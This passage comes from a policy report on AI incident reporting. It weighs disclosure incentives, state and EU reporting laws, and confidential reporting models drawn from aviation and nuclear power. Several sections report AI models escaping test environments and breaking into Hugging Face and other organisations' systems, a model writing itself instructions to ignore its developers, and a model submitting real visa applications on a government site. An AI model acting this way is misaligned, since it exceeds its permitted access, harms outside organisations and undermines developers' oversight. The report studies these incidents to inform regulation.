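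Some AI leaders openly want such rules. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September over the industry's approach to safety. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Developers already knew that their reports could lead to regulation. When Wiener promoted SB 53, a California State Senate press release quoted experts who cited "concerning capability jumps" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting. Both companies kept publishing such reports.

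Careful developers may want mandatory reporting because they share a reputation with careless ones. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible.

### Are the disclosures marketing?

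Critics attribute AI developers' candour about failures to self-interest. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) relays a New York Post investigation's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerated their incidents to win rules that only giant companies could afford. Hussain adds that the timing suggests a carefully sequenced publicity campaign.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and could benefit from looking like cautious leaders. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as its role in killing people in war. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

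The sequence of events doesn't fit a planned publicity campaign well. By Hussain's own account, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, so OpenAI's disclosure was at least partly forced. Meta disclosed its break-in within about a week of learning of it, although Mark Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown. Google did not announce its break-ins before a newspaper reported them.

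The claim about costly rules also fits the state laws poorly. SB 53's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the trade groups complained that it exempted small companies. Other proposals might favour large companies more, for example by requiring expensive testing before any developer could release a model.

But a disclosure can be both accurate and good for business. A story about a model that breaks out of a sealed test makes its developer look careless, but it also makes the model look powerful. If this appeals to investors, the developer has less reason to hide such failures. Companies would then be tempted to publish their dramatic failures and hide the dull ones. OpenAI's September disclosures are some evidence against this, because they included dull failures, such as a model inventing company earnings.

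### How AI compares with the earlier industries

A few large companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Commercial spaceflight also has few companies, but gene therapy in 1999 was spread across dozens of research groups. Companies in a small group can more easily reach an understanding to keep quiet about failures, and each large one has more reason to, because it bears more of any damage to the industry. But with fewer competitors, each can also win more of the customers who leave a company after a failure. Waymo, for example, could win Cruise's customers when Cruise stopped operating in San Francisco.

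AI failures, like harm in a gene therapy trial, are often hard to recognise from outside, which makes it easier for developers to stay silent about them, alone or together. A developer may also keep failures private because competitors could learn from them. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a study in which self-driving car staff described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Developers would have this reason for secrecy even if the public judged each company separately.

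More than a billion people use AI, whereas few had ridden in a robotaxi by 2023, and even fewer had received gene therapy or flown to space. A ban is harder to imagine when so many people would lose something they use, which weakens the shared incentive. But Trout's distinction between everyday and rare failures still applies, because people who use a chatbot learn almost nothing about whether a model might attack a hospital's computers.

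Suppliers and investors that several developers share have the most obvious interest in keeping the whole industry's failures quiet, because they can lose money whichever developer the public blames. Irregular tested models for all four developers involved in the 2026 break-ins. It raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to ComplexDiscovery. An investor with stakes in several developers would be in much the same position as the owner of all four robot makers in the earlier model. Investors do try to shape the rules: Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, has funded campaigns against AI laws. But the idea that any investor has asked a developer to hide a failure is a guess based on investors' interests.

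## What must AI developers report by law?

Several laws require AI developers to report failures to a government, but they mostly cover events that kill or injure someone or cause enormous damage. None clearly covered the break-ins of 2026, so developers largely decided for themselves what to report.

### The main duties

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical reporting laws for frontier AI developers. The EU's AI Act places a separate reporting duty on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, and the EU's AI Office enforces that duty.

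| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as in California | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
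| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | The same | The same | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Act |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
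| What the public sees | Yearly anonymous totals from 2027 | No duty on developers to publish | Yearly anonymous totals from 2029 | No duty on developers to publish |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of yearly sales |

All three states use California's narrowed definition of a critical safety incident. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A model's deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also includes any harm from a catastrophic risk that becomes real.

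A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid a fatal accident would break the law without risking this fine. Both states encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, but don't require it, however capable the models are.

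The EU's voluntary code of practice adds detail to the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also look for incidents themselves, including in news reports and research papers, and give users a way to report them.

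American companies also have more general duties. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to tell the public if there is no data breach and no harm to investors or consumers.

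### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Most of the definition in California's law is easy to rule out for the July 2026 break-in. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and none is known. The law also describes an AI model carrying out a cyberattack on its own, but the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion.

The category for deception is harder to rule out. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure their hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. But exploiting a software flaw does not clearly count as deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could argue that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could therefore justify reporting the break-in, but could probably also defend not reporting it.

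New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, but the answer would have been the same because they use the same definition. For events that meet that definition, their 72-hour deadline is stricter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the 72 hours can start as soon as a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't wait until its investigation is over, as OpenAI did before telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

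New York's original bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the bill covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. The National Law Review also lists a critical failure of technical controls among the bill's examples.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required this. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the break-in. The attack did not lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. Under the European Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

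It is also unclear whether the law covered the model. The duty applies once a developer has put a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. California's law does not have this gap, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the model is on sale.

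The American securities rule did not apply to OpenAI because it had no publicly traded shares. State breach laws would have applied only if the attack had exposed the kinds of personal information they protect.

### The EU's response

JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told EU officials about its models' break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

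The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and use its formal powers if those fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office can demand access to a model, require changes and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw it. On 9 October, the EU's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

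By early December the European Commission had not begun formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the AI Office's inquiries in October as an investigation. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January.

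Those investigations would test how far the AI Act applies to research. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The planned investigations seem to be about how the companies managed their models, not about late reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore face fines for failures they reported to the AI Office themselves. Regulators can't ignore a dangerous failure just because a company reported it. But if reports mainly lead to penalties, other developers will have a reason to interpret "serious incident" as narrowly as they can.

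### How broad should the definition be?

A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable, but officials may learn of a danger only after it has hurt someone. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition. California's first yearly summary may therefore contain little about the break-ins of 2026.

A broad definition of what must be reported could produce so many reports that regulators miss the serious cases. Taken literally, New York's original example of a model acting without a user's request could include an agent that deletes a temporary file nobody mentioned. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and do something like this in one out of 10,000. Their developers would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. The EU's enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web, so each person would have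 to read about 1,000 reports a year.

The original bill limited such cases to events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. But a cautious company might still report trivial events, because it could be fined for omitting a serious event but not for reporting a harmless one. Its lawyers might also write each report so carefully that officials learned little from it.

A better definition might depend on what the model did instead of how much damage it caused. Self-driving car companies must report when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian is unhurt. A similar rule for AI could cover any unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers. That would include the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

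Such a rule probably wouldn't overwhelm regulators. OpenAI had sent about 100 notices to affected organisations by October, and a small team could have read a separate report on each. The rule still wouldn't cover failures inside a developer's own systems, such as when an OpenAI model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. Those failures would need a separate category.

### Who would notice a missing report?

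In the four-company model, a fine for failing to report adds to the cover-up penalty. With a fine of 5, the company would do better by reporting a failure once the chance of discovery exceeded 0.33, rather than 0.40. But if the chance of discovery is only 0.10, the fine would have to be 75, seven and a half times the cost of disclosure, before the company did better by reporting. A confidential report would probably cost the company less than a public one, so a smaller fine might be enough. Raising the chance of discovery above 0.40 would make reporting the better choice without any fine.

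Fines in the American states are small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and less for any larger company. The EU could fine the same company up to $15 million. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 in California and $1.5 million in the EU.

Detecting violations depends heavily on what is public, as a complaint against OpenAI shows. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026. SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they write. In May OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories: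 hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had published assessments of the models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But the Midas Project says that policy doesn't include assessments of loss of control, which looks like the complaint's strongest point. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks, so assigning the tiers privately would not be enough to comply.

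The Midas Project could spot this gap because the assessments should have been public. It could not have made the same check for incident reports, since California keeps them confidential. California's reporting deadline also runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid triggering it by not looking for incidents.

Illinois may do the most to solve this problem. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials it reasonably needs. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A thorough auditor might therefore find an incident that the company never reported.

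In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents and test models, but it has few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More staff would help only if they knew what to investigate. OpenAI reported to the EU that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but outside researchers had discovered the takeover before OpenAI or the AI Office did.

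### Developers' objections

OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, testing or use, according to PYMNTS. This is largely true of behaviour below the legal thresholds. For serious incidents, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. The lack of a standard for other behaviour is a reason to define the duty better. OpenAI has already set its own publication deadlines, so a company can commit to a standard before the law requires one.

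The trade groups' worry about reporting before all the facts are known applies to the other laws too. But Illinois, like California, lets developers amend their reports, and the EU's code separates the first notice from the final analysis. A regulator could still punish a company for an honest early mistake, so a law should make clear that correcting a report is not an admission of dishonesty.

Reports might also reveal trade secrets or security flaws. California and Illinois exempt the reports from public-records requests, and their officials must strongly consider these risks before sharing reports with other parts of government. New York gives its officials more discretion, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). Gluck adds that developers may worry about unverified claims, because the public can also submit reports. But California officials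 have to review only developers' reports and don't have to review the public's.

The objection about research is harder to answer, because a developer that had to report every strange test result to a regulator could avoid trouble by testing less. An exemption for experiments that affect only the developer's own systems would reduce this risk. An exemption for the Hugging Face attack would be harder to justify, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment.

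### The White House accord and Congress

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. In December the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Auditors may find failures that a company has missed or hidden, but hiring them does not require the company to report each failure to the government.

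Congress has considered going further. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. But according to Fischer and Presta, at the end of November no federal law clearly required companies to report AI breakouts.

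A federal law could also reduce reporting. Congress could override the reporting duty in California's SB 53 without replacing it. California and Illinois let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. For Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

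## Does a promise of confidentiality bring more failures to light?

Laws that require AI developers to report failures mostly apply after serious harm, so governments may never hear about near misses. Confidential reporting is meant to collect this information. People describe failures to a body that promises not to reveal their identity, and they may also escape a penalty. American pilots and nuclear plant owners have shared failures in this way for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to share some information privately.

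In the four-company model, confidentiality lowers L, the cost of disclosure. Suppose a confidential report costs the failing company 2 instead of 10. If the failure becomes public anyway, the company loses a further 10 but avoids the cover-up penalty. Reporting is then better for the company than hiding once the chance of discovery exceeds 0.13, compared with 0.40 without confidentiality. Its rivals also avoid the spillover from a public announcement. But the company has this incentive to report only if the public gives it credit for reporting. If customers saw a private report as part of the cover-up, the company would lose 25 upon discovery whether or not it had reported, so reporting would only add to its costs.

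### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

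That airline was United. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that the crew reported the near miss to a new internal programme and United warned all its pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. United does not seem to have hidden the danger, because an account published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, suggests that the airline also told the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information.

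The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in the first six months. Pilots had reason not to confess to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. Their union told the FAA that somebody else would have to receive the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

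The contrast is good evidence that people care who receives their reports. But a senior FAA official had also insisted on strong protection from penalties, so NASA's neutrality may not explain the whole difference.

### What a pilot gives and gets

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA fills in a form with a strip at the top for their name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report and deletes its record of the pilot's identity. It adds the most useful reports to a public database, without names, and destroys the originals. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but cannot order them to act.

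In return, the FAA won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days and had no other violation on record in the previous five years. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot is not competent to fly, so it could have protected the United crew that missed the mountain, but not a crew that survived a crash.

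These terms give even a selfish pilot a reason to report. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake can get protection by reporting it to NASA within 10 days.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. Reports also contributed to larger changes, including a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments.

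How many lives all this has saved is hard to estimate, because nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, and it may rise because more pilots trust the system. Voluntary reports are also unrepresentative, since some people are more willing to report than others.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

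Most of NASA's reports come from individuals, but in the nuclear industry whole companies agreed to reveal their weaknesses to one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant owners realised that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Joseph Rees, a professor at Virginia Tech, studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to this shared fate. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a report for a federal commission, summarises his findings. The institute inspects the company's management as well as the plant, and raises its standards over time. Its board is made up of industry executives, who rarely overrule its staff. If a plant's managers refuse to fix a problem, the institute can take it to the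 company's chief executive.

The inspectors include staff on loan from other companies, who take what they learn back to their own plants. Each plant gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year the institute reveals all the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, and those whose plants got poor grades have to explain them to their peers. Stoneturn Consultants call this "management by embarrassment". The industry's own insurer also charges plants with poor grades higher premiums.

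The institute's hardest test was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in late 1984, the institute's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. They returned for more inspections and kept pressing the owner. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually shut the plant down, and in 1988, more than three years after the first reports, several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs.

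Fear of a common disaster gave the owners a powerful shared incentive to hide failures from the public, but it also made them reveal their failures to one another. They could be candid partly because most had local monopolies at the time, so a competitor could not use a bad grade to win their customers. Rees adds that they hoped to avoid stricter regulation.

Safety improved after Three Mile Island, and Stoneturn Consultants report that the average radiation dose among exposed plant workers fell by more than 90 percent. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC was also inspecting plants and owners had other reasons to improve. Peer inspection also didn't prevent a near miss in 2002 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where acid had eaten deep into the reactor's lid.

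### Should the institute publish its grades?

People who live near a nuclear plant normally can't see its grade. Rees got his documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority rather than the institute. The authority is a federal plant owner and has to answer public records requests.

In 1985 a review commissioned by the utilities recommended naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special help. Stoneturn Consultants report that the industry rejected only this recommendation. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, also said that somebody should publicly identify plants that performed badly year after year. Stoneturn Consultants argue that publication would make the institute more powerful, because poor performers would also face embarrassment outside the industry.

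The institute defends confidentiality by arguing that people speak more freely in private. A consumer group tested this argument in court when it sought the institute's reports on accidents and other safety problems. The institute gave the NRC copies on condition that the agency did not publish them, and said it would stop providing them voluntarily if they became public. Its staff wanted plant workers to reflect openly on their own and their colleagues' mistakes, and thought workers wouldn't do this in public.

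The consumer group had good replies, which the judge set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990). Plant owners already filed other, public incident reports, and the institute conceded that these were truthful as far as they went. Workers probably feared their employers more than the public, yet the institute's reports did not hide workers' identities from employers. The NRC could also demand the information, since it controlled the plants' licences.

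The judge sided with the institute, while admitting that nobody could prove in advance whether publication would make workers less candid. It was enough that the NRC and the institute both believed it would, because publication would then harm their cooperation. An appeals court upheld the result in 1992. It ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). Four judges, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

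The rulings protected a relationship that seemed to be working, but they are weak evidence that the relationship needed secrecy. The same exemption might protect reports that AI developers voluntarily send to the federal government.

### What AI developers share with one another

AI developers have a much looser arrangement than nuclear plant owners. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

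The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as a way to get around their safeguards
- threats to models, such as signs that someone is trying to steal one
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking or at acting without human direction

Developers may use the information they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, including testing models and planning for incidents. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but its brief gives no examples and doesn't say how often members shared anything. The brief also describes no inspections or grades, so a member can keep a failure to itself without facing an inspection by competitors' engineers.

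The break-ins during Irregular's tests were a chance for such a system to be useful. All four developers involved belong to the sharing agreement, but there is no public sign that Anthropic's discovery reached the other three through the Forum. That may be because Irregular knew which clients to contact and warned them itself. A contractor's configuration error also doesn't fit the three categories well, although a model's unexpected ability to break into a company might count as a dangerous capability.

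The Forum's brief also argues that governments should generally leave near misses to voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty to report them would bring in more reports than officials could handle. It warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to the government.

American pilots report many near misses voluntarily, which gives some support to the first argument. But their reports go to a neutral agency that publishes many of them, whereas the Forum's go to other developers. The boundary between a near miss and an incident also matters a great deal. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If reporting is voluntary below that threshold, developers can choose whether to report many events that the public would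 want to know about.

The Forum's second argument is partly right. Telling competitors about a failure should not create a new legal duty, but it should not remove an existing duty to report the failure either.

### Proposals for AI

Before any American state had a law like SB 53, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining three kinds of report. Companies would have to report certain incidents, people could voluntarily report others, and members of the public and journalists could report what they had seen. Each kind would make up for weaknesses in the others. In American healthcare, for example, reliance on voluntary reports had left many incidents unrecorded and produced data that researchers could not compare. Dixon and Frase also wanted every report to use the same basic categories, and an independent agency to investigate the most serious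 cases.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It finds that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well. People will not report their own mistakes to an office that may fine them, but an office that never penalises anyone can't hold a company responsible for harm. The paper therefore suggests that governments may need a separate system for each goal.

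They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. An AI equivalent could take reports from developers' engineers, testing contractors and business customers. This range of sources might matter more than the promise of secrecy, because an engineer can have good reasons to report a near miss even when the company would rather not.

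### What would carry over to AI?

The first difficulty is that removing names may not hide the source of a report in a small industry. There are so many pilots that a report about a misread chart could come from almost any of them. If one of the Forum's six participants describes a failure anonymously, each of the others has only five candidates, and a detail about the model may reveal which one it was. Spaceflight companies raised the same worry about sharing lessons. A neutral body could wait a few months before publishing a report or combine several similar failures in one, but a delay would leave other developers exposed to the danger for longer.

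AI developers might therefore do better to copy the nuclear institute, which named each plant to the executives who heard its grade and relied on them not to repeat the grade to outsiders. This arrangement would suit developers less well than it suited local monopolies, because each developer would be disclosing its failures to competitors.

Trade secrets cause a similar problem. A useful explanation of why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it. Nuclear plants use fairly few designs, so their owners have less to hide from one another. A neutral body could remove sensitive details before passing on a warning, as NASA does with names, but its staff would need to understand the technology well enough to keep the useful part.

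Competition law limits what developers can do with the information. They can probably warn each other about a flaw without much risk, but agreeing to delay new models until everyone had fixed it might look like a cartel. The Forum says it designed its agreement to comply with competition law, and the restriction to nine purposes presumably helps. A government agency could avoid some of this difficulty by receiving the reports and sending out warnings, so competitors would not have to negotiate.

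Governments would also have to decide what protection to offer. A regulator could waive its own fines for a near miss that a developer reported promptly, but it could not stop victims from suing. The limits of the aviation waiver would be a sensible starting point. With similar limits, a waiver for AI developers would cover a model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers, if nobody outside the company suffered. It should exclude a break-in at another organisation, even if nobody was hurt, because that is more like an accident than a near miss.

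### Who would receive the reports?

The FAA's failure in 1975 suggests that this choice could determine whether anyone reports at all. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent case that a developer, Anthropic, voluntarily reported to the government. During a test, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Anthropic made the case public in October.

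That month the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process for reporting them to federal officials. The department is a large potential customer for AI, so it will struggle to look as neutral as NASA did. Developers may still report a serious breach, especially if they expect the victim to notice it, but they have less reason to volunteer an embarrassing near miss.

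Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would operate without government oversight. That could make it easier for developers to speak freely. But the nuclear institute had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that charged more for bad grades. Without either, the AI body would have only embarrassment to put pressure on its members.

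In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, so that lessons from serious ones would not stay within a single company or country (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). The pilot would have to overcome the same problems in several legal systems at once.

### Does confidentiality protect the public or the industry?

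Confidential sharing can help an industry hide its failures. It may even lead many companies to keep one company's secret, because each company that receives a report promises not to repeat it. The people most at risk may hear nothing, as with Dow's warning to Goodrich. People living near Peach Bottom, for example, had no access to the inspectors' warnings.

Defenders of confidentiality usually argue that without it there would be no report to publish. The lack of reports to the FAA in 1975 supports this argument, which is convincing for near misses that outsiders would never discover. It is much less convincing when a regulator already has the power to demand the facts, as the NRC did. It also does not justify hiding a danger from people who could protect themselves if they knew about it.

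NASA's aviation reporting system protects the people who report without hiding the hazards. Anyone can search its database and read what went wrong, but not who was flying. The nuclear institute keeps each plant's grade from the public, though that is the information people living nearby would most want. A reporting system for AI should follow aviation and publish a description of each hazard, even if readers can sometimes guess which developer was responsible. Some developers would then report less, but sharing reports only among developers would leave the public no better informed.

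## Who can reveal a failure when the company will not?

Confidential reporting depends on someone choosing to report. If a company hides a failure, it becomes public only if someone else reveals it, such as an accident investigator, an evaluator with access to the company's systems, an employee, a victim or a journalist. In the four-company model, q is the chance that a hidden failure becomes public, and it rises as these people become more likely to reveal one.

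Suppose investigators, evaluators, employees and the outside world each had a 15 percent chance of revealing a failure, whatever the others did. The chance that at least one would reveal it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent, which is above the 40 percent at which the robot maker does better to disclose. But they tend to notice the same failures. All of them may hear about an AI model that shuts down a hospital's computers, while perhaps none will hear about a model that deceives its developer during training.

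### Accident investigators

The NTSB, which investigated the SpaceShipTwo crash, can examine evidence without a company's permission. Federal law lets its investigators enter an accident site, test the wreckage, copy company records and issue subpoenas that courts can enforce. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's regulators. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one political party. This independence has limits. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

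The NTSB needs help from the companies it investigates, because their engineers know the machines best. It makes them "parties" to the investigation, which lets them help gather facts and propose findings. They cannot send lawyers as their representatives, write the conclusions or release evidence without approval. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after Tesla published details that the board had not yet checked. (Tesla said it had decided to withdraw.)

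The NTSB publishes much of the evidence as well as its conclusions. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the board revealed that Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes, although in most of them another vehicle had hit Uber's.

The NTSB cannot fine anyone or write safety rules, which gives companies less reason to fight it. Plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use its conclusions as evidence, although they can use the facts it collects. But the board usually starts with an accident that is already public. It could hardly have investigated the 2019 damage to SpaceShipTwo's tail unless somebody had reported it.

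In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, outlined what outside investigators should find out after a model misbehaves and what access they might need. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones more deeply, according to The Decoder. The main questions would be what "motives" led a model to misbehave and how its training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would investigate or at least review the company's work.

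An AI agency would need the power to demand evidence even more than the NTSB does, because a plane crash leaves wreckage in a field, while the evidence about an AI model is almost entirely on its developer's computers. The agency would have to be able to order the developer to preserve the model and its records, and to let investigators run experiments on the model.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

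The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders can learn without such powers, and what they miss. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

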